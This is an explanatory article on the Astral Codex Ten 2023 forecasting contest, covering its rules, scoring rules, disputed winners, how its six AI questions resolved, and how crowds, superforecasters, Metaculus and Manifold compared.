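# The Astral Codex Ten 2023 prediction contest and "Who Predicted 2023?"

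## How the contest was run, scored and won

In December 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published fifty yes-or-no questions about 2023 and asked readers to put a probability on each. The questions covered the war in Ukraine, American and British politics, financial markets, Covid and technology, and six were about artificial intelligence. Two forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, opened the same questions to their users. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money and the price of a share serves as the probability. Metaculus combines its users' probability forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. Alexander compared individual readers, crowds and markets on the same questions in *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

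The contest grew out of the predictions Alexander had published every year since 2014. He graded himself on calibration, checking, for example, that about 80% of the things he called 80% likely came true. For 2021, 20 of his 23 predictions at that level did, as he reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions* (2022). But calibration is a weak test. Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student, pointed out that someone who gives a random team a 50% chance in every basketball game will end the season almost perfectly calibrated without having told anyone anything useful. So for 2022 Marks and Eric Neyman, who studies algorithms for combining forecasts, turned Alexander's list into a contest with a proper score. It drew 508 entrants, and 71 questions counted. Entrants could not look at prediction markets or spend more than five minutes researching a question, and if they left an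 answer blank, Alexander's published forecast was used instead. The prize was "eternal glory" and a subscription to the blog. Answering 50% throughout would have scored 40.21 and perfect foresight 0; the winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, scored 25.68, according to Astral Codex Ten (2023). After a participant found mistakes in how the organisers had ruled on some questions, Alexander honoured seven people for the top five places.

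### The 2023 rules

For 2023, Alexander wanted a question set that could serve as a common standard for forecasters and forecasting sites. He laid out the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*. Each answer was a whole number from 1 to 99, giving the percentage chance of yes. The contest had two stages.

In Blind Mode, open until 10 January 2023, entrants were not allowed to look at markets or other people's answers, and the five-minute limit on research still applied. These rules relied on trust, though Metaculus helped a little by hiding its users' combined forecasts until 10 January.

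Full Mode ran until 1 February. Entrants could use any source, and almost nothing counted as cheating. Alexander released the Blind Mode answers without names, along with the reader-survey answers of everyone who had agreed to share them, so that people could try different ways of combining the forecasts. He suggested on Astral Codex Ten that they might give double weight to people with PhDs or exclude all Australians.

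Entrants could skip questions as long as they answered at least a quarter of them (13). A skipped question would earn an average score. Alexander promised at least four prizes of $500: one for the winner of each mode, one for the best Blind Mode entrant who had answered most or all of the questions, and one for an entrant drawn at random. If an event happened before a stage's deadline, he would remove the question from that stage so that early entrants were not at a disadvantage.

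Alexander was also the judge. Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) stated that all questions would resolve according to his judgment. This worried some people. One reader listed seven questions on which most of the uncertainty was about how Alexander would rule rather than what would happen.

Blind Mode drew 3,295 entries and Full Mode 460, which makes 3,755, but Alexander's results post gives a total of 4,215. The difference is exactly 460, so somebody probably counted Full Mode twice. The error doesn't seem to have affected the Blind Mode rankings. Alexander reported that his 400th place put him in the 88th percentile, which is right for a field of 3,295. In a field of 4,215 he would have been above the 90th.

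### Two ways to score a forecast

Neyman scored the entries with a logarithmic score, but Alexander had not settled on a rule when entries opened. Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten quoted the entry form as saying that he would use a proper scoring rule, "probably Brier score". One of them objected that people who made different assumptions about the rule were playing different games. In February 2024, Jordan Breffle, an entrant who built an app for exploring the data, still described the contest as Brier-scored in *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024).

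The Brier score is the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to yes, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

logarithmic score = ln(q)

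Here q is p if the event happened and 1 − p if it didn't. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. Both scores are proper, which means forecasters get their best score on average by stating the probability they believe.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event 95% and another gives it 60%. The table shows both scores, with the logarithmic one multiplied by 100.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
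|---|---|---|
| Brier, 95% forecast | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Brier, 60% forecast | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Logarithmic, 95% forecast | −5.1 | −299.6 |
| Logarithmic, 60% forecast | −51.1 | −91.6 |

On the logarithmic score, the bolder forecaster gains about 46 points on the other if the event happens and loses about 208 if it doesn't. The bolder forecast does better on average only if the true chance is above roughly 82%, compared with 77.5% on the Brier score. The two scores differ most near the ends of the scale. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a Brier score only 0.08 worse than a forecast of 95%, but it loses another 161 logarithmic points. If the event does happen, the 99% forecast earns just 4 more logarithmic points, so a single reckless answer can cancel the gains from many sensible ones on that score.

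### Which Metaculus score?

Alexander wrote that Neyman had used "the Metaculus scoring function", and linked to a help page. The trouble, as readers soon noticed, is that Metaculus has several. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes three main candidates, all built on the logarithmic score:

- The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. It is 100 × (log₂ q + 1), so 50% earns exactly 0.
- The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's. It is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's ln q and the average ln q of all the others on that question.
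- The Relative score, which Metaculus was phasing out by late 2023, compares a forecast with the median forecast of the others.

The results fit neither the Baseline score nor the Relative score. Alexander put the median entrant at 0 and an imaginary entrant who answered 50% to everything very slightly above that. On the Baseline score, the imaginary entrant would get exactly 0. The Relative score sets its zero at a crowd forecast, and crowd forecasts beat the great majority of individuals in this contest, so answering 50% throughout would have scored well below zero.

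That leaves the Peer score, which also fits the rule that an entrant who skips a question gets the average, since the average Peer score on any question is 0. Metaculus recommends it for comparing people who have not all answered the same questions. The results post doesn't confirm that the contest used the Peer score, so this remains an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The mean Peer score is 0 by definition, but Alexander mistakenly wrote that this was true of the median participant. The median is usually higher, because a few terrible forecasts lower the mean. Suppose five people forecast an event that happens, and four say 70% while one says 1%. The four get Peer scores of about +106 each and the fifth gets about −425, so the scores add up to 0 but the median is +106. Metaculus reports a median Peer score of +2 across the questions on its own site. Alexander's zero is most likely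 the mean, since he compared answering 50% throughout with "someone who got the mean on each question". An entrant who scored 0 therefore probably finished somewhat below the middle of the field. Percentiles avoid this problem because they depend only on rank.

### Playing to win

A proper score gives forecasters the best average result when they report what they believe, but a prize for first place can reward exaggeration. Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely. On the Baseline score, predicting 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, for an average of +28. Predicting 90% earns +85 or −232, for an average of +21. Someone who exaggerates like this on every question will usually finish lower, but their possible results are more spread out, which can give them a better chance of coming first.

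Several readers noticed this within days of the announcement. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, one of them later worked out how far to take it, using a toy contest in which everyone forecasts fifty coin flips. The honest forecast is 50% for every flip, but a player has to call some flips with certainty to win. Each extra call halves the chance of getting them all right. Twelve calls are close to the right number against about 3,000 competitors, and the chance that all twelve are right is 1 in 4,096. A player who makes far fewer calls will lose to somebody luckier, while one who makes many more will almost certainly miss some. The chance of calling all fifty correctly is about one in a quadrillion. In general, a player should call about log₂ of the number of players.

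The same reader doubted that the trick would help much in the real contest, because honest forecasts already differed so widely that adding noise on purpose would barely improve anyone's odds. A person who correctly saw that a consensus of 70% should be 2% would gain far more than anyone who added noise.

Still, some entrants had done this successfully the year before. Kupyn said afterwards that he had chosen his 2022 answers to maximise his chance of winning. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, so he shifted his forecasts on inflation and asset prices in the direction an invasion would move them. That way, they would all be right or wrong together. He reasoned that finishing last was no worse than finishing second. Zach Stein-Perlman, a forecaster at the research group AI Impacts who finished 8th, admitted in the pseudonym field of his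 entry form that he was being deliberately overconfident.

The contest still has some use as a measure of skill, but the very top of the table is the least reliable evidence of it. Metaculus reduces the problem in its own tournaments by dividing the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, so forecasters who finish well but not first still win money.

### Two lists of winners

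In March 2024 Alexander named five winners for Blind Mode. Small Singapore, who had left no other information and was not answering emails, came first. Ian, who was equally hard to trace, came second. Vaclav Rozhon, a PhD student in theoretical computer science, was third, followed by Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, and Kiran Saini, a trainee surgeon in Oxford.

Most of the Full Mode winners had long experience of forecasting. Douglas Campbell, an economics professor who runs his own prediction market, had the highest score in either mode. Alexander then listed Wilson Chan, a software engineer; Leonard B., a property developer and superforecaster (someone recognised for unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments); Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute; Andrey S, a psychologist in Israel; and Max Langenkamp, who works on biosecurity.

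Another Adam, a software product manager who came 8th in Blind Mode, won a separate prize for the best score among those who answered all fifty questions.

Then Alexander's helpers began sending entrants their scores and found that the scoring criteria were ambiguous. Under one algorithm the published winners stood. Under the other, he announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320*, the winners were:

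- Datscilly, a professional forecaster for Metaculus who had led its accuracy rankings from 2018 to 2021
- Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Josh King, a technology lawyer
- Phil G, a software engineer
- Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of humans and AIs

He did not say which mode each of them had entered. Some people he had already named also moved up. Karger was now 1st in Full Mode, and Peter Wildeford, a superforecaster, went from 12th to 2nd. Adam the product manager rose from 8th to 1st in Blind Mode.

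Alexander never explained in that thread what the ambiguity was. Adam's jump suggests that it concerned skipped questions. If his was the best complete entry and he came 8th, all seven people ahead of him had skipped at least one question. By one reader's count, about 51% of entrants answered every question. If skipping did not affect rank, the chance that the top seven had all skipped questions would be under 1%.

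The formulas point in the same direction. On any one question the Baseline, Peer and Relative scores differ from one another, for practical purposes, only by a fixed amount and a change of scale. They therefore rank people who answered everything in the same order, and switching between them could reshuffle the table only through the blanks. (A switch to the Brier score could have done it too, so this is not proof.)

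The most likely cause is how the scores were averaged. The scores that Alexander eventually released ran from 0.275 down to −2.185, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 322*. Those numbers are too small to be totals over fifty questions, because one confident mistake can lower a score by about 4 points before Metaculus multiplies by 100. They look like averages per question, which can be taken over all fifty questions or only over the ones a person answered. For example, one entrant might answer twenty questions and beat the field by 0.30 on each, while another answers all fifty and beats it by 0.20 on each. The first entrant leads 0.30 to 0.20 if totals are divided by the number of questions answered, but trails 0.12 to 0.20 if they are divided by fifty.

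Small Singapore came forward about a month after the results, after checking his email. He was Daniel M, a data analyst from Chicago with no formal forecasting experience beyond some betting on the 2016 election. He said in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323* that he relied on intuition and skipped any question he knew nothing about. Under the announced rules, each skipped question should have earned him only an average score. If the divisor was the problem, the second list follows those rules more closely than the first.

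## The six AI questions and how they resolved

Three of the six AI questions resolved yes and three resolved no. The table shows Manifold's prices in mid-February 2023, about two weeks after Full Mode closed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had just bet on all six, so each price is already slightly closer to his view.

| No. | Question | Manifold, mid-February 2023 | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Will OpenAI release GPT-4 in 2023? | 91% | Yes |
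| 41 | Will an image model win Alexander's bet on compositionality in 2023, to Edwin Chen's satisfaction? | about 71% | No |
| 45 | Will an ordinary person be able to take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on 1 January 2024? | 21% | No |
| 47 | Will a deepfake that causes real damage make the front page of a major news source in 2023? | 39% | Yes |
| 49 | Will AI win a programming competition in 2023? | 42% | No |
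| 50 | Will someone release "DALL-E, but for videos" in 2023? | 85% | Yes |

At that time Metaculus gave about 35% on the deepfake question and a figure in the low 90s on the video question.

Manifold favored the correct answer on four of the six questions and the wrong answer on the image bet and the deepfake question. Its average Brier score was 0.19, modestly better than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% on every question. The two misses account for about 78% of its total score. They were also the questions whose answers depended most on a judge. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader listed seven questions as depending on the judge's ruling, including these two and the programming and video questions.

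### The bet on image models

Question 41 grew out of a bet Alexander made with a reader in June 2022. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it was bad at compositionality, which means combining the parts of a description correctly. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, he got most of the shapes and colours in the wrong arrangement. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such problems within months. A commenter called Vitor thought this naive, arguing that the failures came from the lack of any internal model of the world and that truly solving them would be about as hard as building human-level AI.

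They put $100 on it. Alexander later reprinted the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. There were five prompts:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
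- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, they would give the five prompts to the best image model then available and generate ten images for each. A prompt would count as a success if at least one of its ten images matched it in every detail, and Alexander needed three successes out of five. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

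The "one in ten" requirement is generous. If a model gets a prompt right in a fraction p of its images, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A model that is right 10% of the time will therefore pass about 65% of the time, and one that is right 5% of the time will pass about 40% of the time. The requirement that an image be "right in every particular" is much stricter, and someone has to decide what counts as a bell or as red.

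In September 2022, Alexander declared in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won the bet. By his count, Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Another Google model, Parti, had passed two and produced a correct image for a third on its eleventh try. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had passed none. Imagen did not generate images of people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

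Many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to label data and evaluate AI models, showed the images to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, because some thought the "bell" was a globe near the animal's rear. None thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and nobody mentioned a cathedral or a fox in lipstick. Then 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, a smaller difference than a jump from no successes to three would suggest. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for 2025.

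When the contest opened that December, forecasters already knew that Chen had judged Imagen successful on one of five prompts. Question 41 named Chen as the judge, and the probability on Manifold was still about 71% two months later.

Chen ran the test again in January 2024, with ten images per prompt from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and ten from Midjourney. Five raters judged each image. All fifty Midjourney images failed (Chen, 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*). DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, getting nine of ten cats right and two of ten farmers. The other farmers failed mostly because the basketballs looked orange. None of its images for the other three prompts succeeded.

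The astronaut question was the close one, because two images nearly passed. Surge AI showed them to professional image prompt writers without telling them what the pictures were supposed to show. In one image they saw lipstick, but the fox was floating beside the astronaut instead of being held. In the other the astronaut was holding the fox, but they saw a cherry or a tongue at its mouth, not lipstick. Withholding the prompt was sensible, since people who know it tend to see what they are looking for.

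Manifold's market on whether an image model would win Scott Alexander's bet stood at 62% while traders waited for the verdict. The verdict made them furious, and one asked, "Are you kidding me?" Metaculus had been even more confident, closing at 90% on *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). These late odds did not affect how the two sites ranked in the contest, because Alexander compared their January and February forecasts.

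In February, some of the miss was about the technology. DALL-E 3 didn't exist yet, and when it arrived, it still could not put a bell on a llama's tail. By December, people could run the prompts themselves, and the main uncertainty was how strict Chen would be. A more lenient judge could have passed the astronaut and given Alexander his third success. Luck also mattered. A model that gets a prompt right 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so a second batch might have gone the other way. But the forecasters at 90% had little excuse, since Chen had shown in 2022 exactly how he graded.

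In late 2024 people began to report that Google's Imagen 3 had met the bet's conditions. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a reader tried the five prompts and found the results fairly convincing, but worried that Chen, a very strict grader, might not think the basketball was red enough. Alexander scored a set of Imagen 3 pictures from that December at three out of five, which would have been enough. He tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and let the bet run to its end date.

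On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used to generate images, got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 (Surge AI's raters) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI's raters) | Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
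|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | Fail | 0 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| Cat | Pass | 9 of 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Split 5–5 | 0 of 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Astronaut | Fail | 0 of 10 | Fail | Pass |
| Farmer | Fail | 2 of 10 | Pass | Pass |

Alexander was right about the three years, but not about the few months. He conceded on Astral Codex Ten that the judges had probably been right to reject the earlier models, which were "sort of blundering about" and getting some pictures right by coincidence. GPT-4o still failed when he asked for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth.

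### The deepfake nobody can name

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. To count for question 47, a deepfake had to cause real damage and make the front page of a major news source, and the harm had to come "directly from the victim believing the deepfake". A reader on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that this seemed to exclude a case where Alice fakes a video of Bob committing a crime and a jury convicts him, because Bob is the one harmed but the jury believed the video. Another reader thought the question had arguably come true before the contest began, because a fake video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender had circulated early in the war in Ukraine.

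The Manifold price on this question rose from 39% in February to 90% at the close, as Manifold's *Markets by ACX Bot* shows. The Metaculus forecast rose from about 35% to 75% during the year. Metaculus forecasters still disagreed widely at the end, with a central range from 61% to 85%, according to Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage make the* (2022).

Alexander ruled yes. He did not say in his results post which deepfake had counted, and Metaculus does not name one either.

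One candidate is the May 2023 hoax in which a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online. Fortune reported that it caused a brief market selloff. Investors who believed the picture and sold would count as victims under the criteria, though people could dispute whether a fake photograph of a building is a deepfake. There is no evidence that Alexander based his ruling on this case.

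Without a known case, it's impossible to say what the February forecasters got wrong. They may have underestimated how soon somebody would do serious harm with a deepfake, or they may have been right about that but wrong about how lenient Alexander would be in resolving the question. The result is therefore very weak evidence about anyone's ability to forecast AI, even though the question counted as much as any other in the scores.

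### GPT-4 and video

The GPT-4 question was the simplest of the six and needed no judgment to resolve. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, six weeks after Full Mode closed. Manifold's 91% was, if anything, a little low. The crowd on Metaculus' *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* had reached 99.9% by the time that question resolved.

The technical breakthrough suggested by the question "DALL-E, but for videos" had happened before 2023. In September 2022 Meta AI (2022) presented Make-A-Video, a system that turns a line of text into a short clip, along with a research paper and a plan to release a demo. Google had a similar system, Imagen Video, which one reader of the contest announcement thought had settled the question before the year began.

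The remaining uncertainty was whether a company would release such a tool. The videos had to be at least ten seconds long but did not have to be good. By the end of 2023, the available tools were disappointing but easily met this standard. The Manifold market closed at 95%.

This was the only AI question on which Ezra Karger, the forecasting researcher who did very well in Full Mode, differed sharply from the crowd. He told Alexander that his answer was more than 15 percentage points away from the average of Manifold and a group of superforecasters he had selected. He didn't say in which direction, but Manifold was already at about 80%, so he had little room to go 15 points higher unless those superforecasters were well below the market.

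### Programming contests

Question 49 could resolve yes only if a major news outlet reported that an AI had won a programming competition. The criteria also mentioned the "average big tech company employee", apparently to show how good the human competitors had to be. A reader objected that the average Amazon employee probably works in a warehouse.

In February, Manifold gave AI a 42% chance of winning a programming competition in 2023, which was fairly high for something nobody had yet done. Metaculus was more doubtful over the year as a whole. Its crowd's Baseline score on *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* was 47.2, the score a forecaster would have got by saying about 31% all year. By the close, both sites were at 3% or less. AI was already useful for programming in 2023, but no contest win was reported, so forecasters who said yes on this question were wrong about what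 would happen, not about how the question would be judged.

The next year's narrower question was whether an AI would win a contest on Codeforces, a site that runs regular programming competitions. The crowd gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved no (RyanBeck, 2024, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*).

The gap then closed quickly. In July 2025, OpenAI entered a model in the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, against some of the world's best competitive programmers. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who had once worked at OpenAI, narrowly beat it after ten hours, according to Slashdot's *Exhausted Man Defeats AI Model In World Coding Championship* (2025).

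Two months later an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main competition for university teams, while the best human team solved eleven. The system worked under the same time limit but was not an official entrant, so a judge as strict as Chen might still have refused to call it a win. But less than two years after question 49 closed, AI was at least capable of winning such a contest.

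### Across the bay

The taxi question left less room for argument because it depended on whether a person could take the ride on 1 January 2024, and nobody could. Manifold put the probability at 21% in February. The Metaculus crowd did well, with a Baseline score of 82.2 on Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022), equivalent to forecasting about 12% all year.

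The driverless car industry went backwards in 2023. In October, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise had been one of two companies carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver, and its suspension left only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The trip from Oakland required more than city driving, because the direct route is a freeway over the Bay Bridge. Waymo began testing driverless cars on San Francisco area freeways in August 2024, at first carrying only its own employees and avoiding rush hour. The public got no such rides that year, so Manifold's question *Will Waymo give public driverless rides on any SF freeways by the end of 2024* resolved no.

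Waymo opened Bay Area freeways to paying passengers in November 2025 and extended its service south to San Jose, but it gave riders freeway access gradually. One user commenting on Manifold's *Will I be able to hail a driverless autonomous vehicle from SF* had approval for the whole service area but was still on a waiting list for the freeways. San Jose is on the same side of the bay as San Francisco, but for the ride in question 45, Waymo also has to pick people up in Oakland and carry them over the bridge.

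## Individuals, superforecasters, crowds and markets compared

Alexander wanted to know whether it is better to trust one gifted person, a group of experts, a crowd or a market. He worked out where each would have finished in the contest and published the ranking on Astral Codex Ten. The table lists them from lowest to highest.

| Forecast | Method | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on everything | None | Just above the mean score |
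| Median superforecaster | The middle scorer among 56 superforecasters who entered | 70th |
| Returning top scorers | Average result of five people from the top 15 in 2022 | 88th |
| Manifold | Market prices | 89th |
| All entrants combined | Average of everyone's answers to each question | 95th |
| Superforecasters combined | Average of the superforecasters' answers | Between 95th and 98th |
| Samotsvety | One member's answers, shown to the rest of the team | 98th |
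| Metaculus | Users' forecasts, weighted by past record | 99.5th |
| Ezra Karger | Market prices, selected superforecasters and Karger's own judgment | Above 99.9th |

The result from Samotsvety, a forecasting team that usually wins contests like this one, is the hardest to check. The team could not enter for legal reasons, so it sent Alexander its answers later, and he took it on trust that they dated from January.

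Only four entrants beat Karger, among them Small Singapore and Douglas Campbell, the winners of the two modes. (Without the double-counted entries, Karger's percentile is 99.87, a hair below the published figure.)

### Why averages do so well

The median superforecaster beat 70% of participants, while the average of all 56 superforecasters' answers beat more than 95%.

Suppose three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast is 70%, and it scores 0.09. The improvement is not a coincidence, because for any group of forecasts pᵢ with average p̄ and outcome o:

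(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree, and it can't be negative. So the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters' average score, and its advantage is largest when they disagree most. The same guarantee holds for the logarithmic score, though the formula is less tidy.

That alone would not put the average in the 95th percentile. In the example, the person who said 90% beat it. But someone who is bolder than the crowd will be right on some questions and wrong on others, so while many people beat the average on any single question, very few stay ahead of it over fifty.

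Averaging can't remove a mistake that most entrants share, however many entrants there are. On average, entrants gave Russia a 33% chance of capturing Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine a 44% chance of capturing Luhansk and a 34% chance of capturing Sevastopol. None of the three cities changed hands. A reader on Astral Codex Ten calculated that if only one side could break through, these forecasts implied a roughly 80% chance that one of them would.

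A simple model separates the two kinds of error. If forecasters share an error b, and their individual errors around it are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is

b² + σ²/n

If σ is 25 percentage points, individual errors move the average of 56 people by about 3.3 points and the average of 3,295 people by about 0.4. Adding people beyond the first few dozen therefore removes little error, and the size of the error they share matters more. This is probably why 56 superforecasters beat a crowd almost sixty times as large. In the discussion under *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best*, one participant reported a correlation of about −0.08 between the number of forecasters on a question and the Brier score, so larger crowds did slightly better.

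The crowd's aggregate forecast placed at the 95th percentile in 2023 but only at the 84th in 2022, as another Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out. The reader wondered if the larger field explained the improvement, but under the model above, the 508 entrants of 2022 were already enough to cancel nearly all the individual error. The different set of questions is a more likely explanation.

### Luck at the top of the table

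Metaculus scored at the 99.5th percentile, so about 19 of the 3,755 entries beat it. Alexander thought most of those people were lucky, and in a field this large some of them must have been. If a thousand entrants were all slightly worse than Metaculus, and each had a 2% chance of beating it in any given year, about twenty would beat it every year, and they would mostly be different people each time.

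Small Singapore, the Blind Mode winner, credited "all success to luck" and to absorbing large amounts of Twitter, according to Astral Codex Ten. Campbell, who had the highest score overall, said he had mostly not done much research and had consulted Metaculus for a few questions.

The five returning top scorers averaged the 88th percentile in 2023, which gives a rough estimate of how much luck contributed to their 2022 results. They should have averaged around the 50th percentile if those results had been pure luck, and stayed near the 98th if they had been pure skill. On a bell curve, the top 15 of the 508 entrants in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) would be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the 88th percentile is about 1.2 above it, so the returning scorers kept roughly half their lead. Alexander thought most winners have about 90th-percentile skill and owe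 the rest of their ranking to luck. Both estimates rest on five people who chose to come back, and another five could easily have given a different answer.

One reader suggested a better test, which was to simulate a contest in which everyone knows the same amount, with random noise added to match the spread of the real answers. If the real winner scored no higher than the luckiest simulated player, the win would not be a sign of special skill.

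### Karger's method

Alexander made a possible exception for Karger, who had finished 7th in the 2022 contest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Karger started with Manifold's prices. He then compared them with the Blind Mode answers of only those superforecasters who gave the S&P 500 and Bitcoin each a 30% to 80% chance of rising over the year.

This filter was clever because anyone who is nearly certain which way either asset's price will go is claiming to know something that the professional investors who trade it all day don't. A person who makes that claim in a five-minute exercise is probably overconfident on other questions too.

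Karger then adjusted the numbers by hand, giving the superforecasters less weight where news had come out since they answered. On six questions he ended up more than 15 percentage points from the average of his two sources. Besides the AI video question, these asked whether

- Donald Trump would be the favorite for the Republican nomination
- the Supreme Court would rule against affirmative action
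- Trump would tweet
- inflation would average above 4%
- Bitcoin would rise.

Of the six questions, only the one on inflation resolved no. Differences that large must have helped or hurt him a lot, depending on their direction.

A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that Karger, as a Full Mode entrant, could look at Metaculus' forecasts before submitting his own, and so could use the very forecasts he was trying to beat. Alexander called this a good point, but replied that most Full Mode entrants had the same advantage and still failed to beat Metaculus. His reply only partly answers the objection, since with 460 people trying, a few would succeed by chance. Karger's 7th place in 2022 is better evidence of his skill, because entrants that year were not allowed to consult markets.

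Alexander concluded that Metaculus was more accurate than prediction markets, superforecasters and simple crowds, and probably more accurate than Samotsvety most of the time. He thought a few people, perhaps including Karger, might beat it consistently, but that one contest was not enough to identify them. He still considered markets and superforecasters useful because they are faster and easier to consult.

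### Did Manifold really lose to a random crowd?

Alexander wrote that Manifold's markets averaged about 150 participants and did worse than the median answer of 150 randomly chosen entrants. "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value!" he wrote, and suggested that someone double-check the result.

A reader compared the scores of Manifold's prices from the Blind Mode deadline with those of the crowd's median and mean answers, and posted the results on Astral Codex Ten. The median came first, Manifold second and the mean last. The order was the same on the logarithmic score.

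Alexander's result may not contradict this. He explained averaging with an example in which 80% and 90% become 85%, which is both the mean and the median, so it isn't clear which he used for the crowd forecast that placed in the 95th percentile. If he used the median, he and the reader agree on the order. But the reader found only a tiny gap between the median and Manifold, with a likelihood ratio of less than two to one. That is less than 69 logarithmic points over the whole contest (multiplying by 100, as Metaculus does).

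A single question could change a total score by more than the gap between markets and crowds, which was less than 69 points. Bitcoin ended 2023 above $30,000, which few people expected. A forecaster who gave this a 25% chance beat one who gave it 10% by 100 × ln(0.25/0.10), or about 92 points. Over fifty questions, that is 1.8 points per question, when the best entrant in the contest averaged 27.5. Both forecasters thought the event unlikely, and one year's results could not show which of them had better reasons. The gap is therefore very weak evidence about whether markets are worse than crowds.

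The number of traders is also uncertain. Alexander gave a range of 80 to 1,500 per market, and the upper end looks like a year-end figure, because the market on whether Vladimir Putin would stay in power finished with 1,460 traders, according to Manifold. His average of 150 fits a year-end count less well, since 38 of the fifty markets finished with an average of about 300 traders. If he did use late counts, the prices he scored came from far fewer people than he assumed, and comparing them with 150 entrants was unfair. The unfairness may be small, though, because on the model above, cutting a random group from 150 people to 40 only increases the noise in its average from about 2 percentage points to 4.

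How the traders' money was distributed probably matters more. An average weights everybody equally, but on Manifold a user with a lot of play money can move the price alone. Question 14 was whether China would report more than 25 million Covid cases, and it didn't. According to a reader who followed the market, one user was convinced the answer had to be yes, bought most of the Yes shares and pushed the price to about 90%.

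Someone who referred to Manifold as "we" replied that the site had been much smaller at the start of 2023 and had since become more accurate, but still found the result striking and saw structural reasons for it. The same person introduced a market on whether Manifold would beat Metaculus in the 2024 contest, and traders put the chance at 18%.

*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a March 2023 analysis by a Metaculus employee, had already found Metaculus more accurate on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over the life of each question, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. The difference was far too large to be due to chance if the questions were independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, so forecasts on them could be wrong together. Metaculus users were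 also already interested in the questions, and some of the Manifold copies probably had fewer than ten trades. A commenter looked forward to Alexander's contest as a fairer test because both sites would open the same questions.

The comparison was fairer, but Alexander placed both sites "somewhere in the middle" of their January and February scores, so in effect they had more recent news than Blind Mode entrants. Their users also weren't limited to five minutes of research. These advantages apply equally to both sites, so they don't explain why Metaculus beat Manifold, but they do make both look better relative to the Blind Mode crowd.

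Alexander also combined the two modes into one ranking because their median scores were almost identical. He couldn't explain the similarity, which is surprising because Full Mode entrants had much more information. It would make sense if Neyman used the Peer score and scored each mode separately. The mean in each mode would then be 0 by definition, however well informed the entrants were, and the medians would be close too. A given score would also have been harder to earn in Full Mode, where rivals were better informed, so the combined percentiles would mix two different scales.

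### What surprised the forecasters

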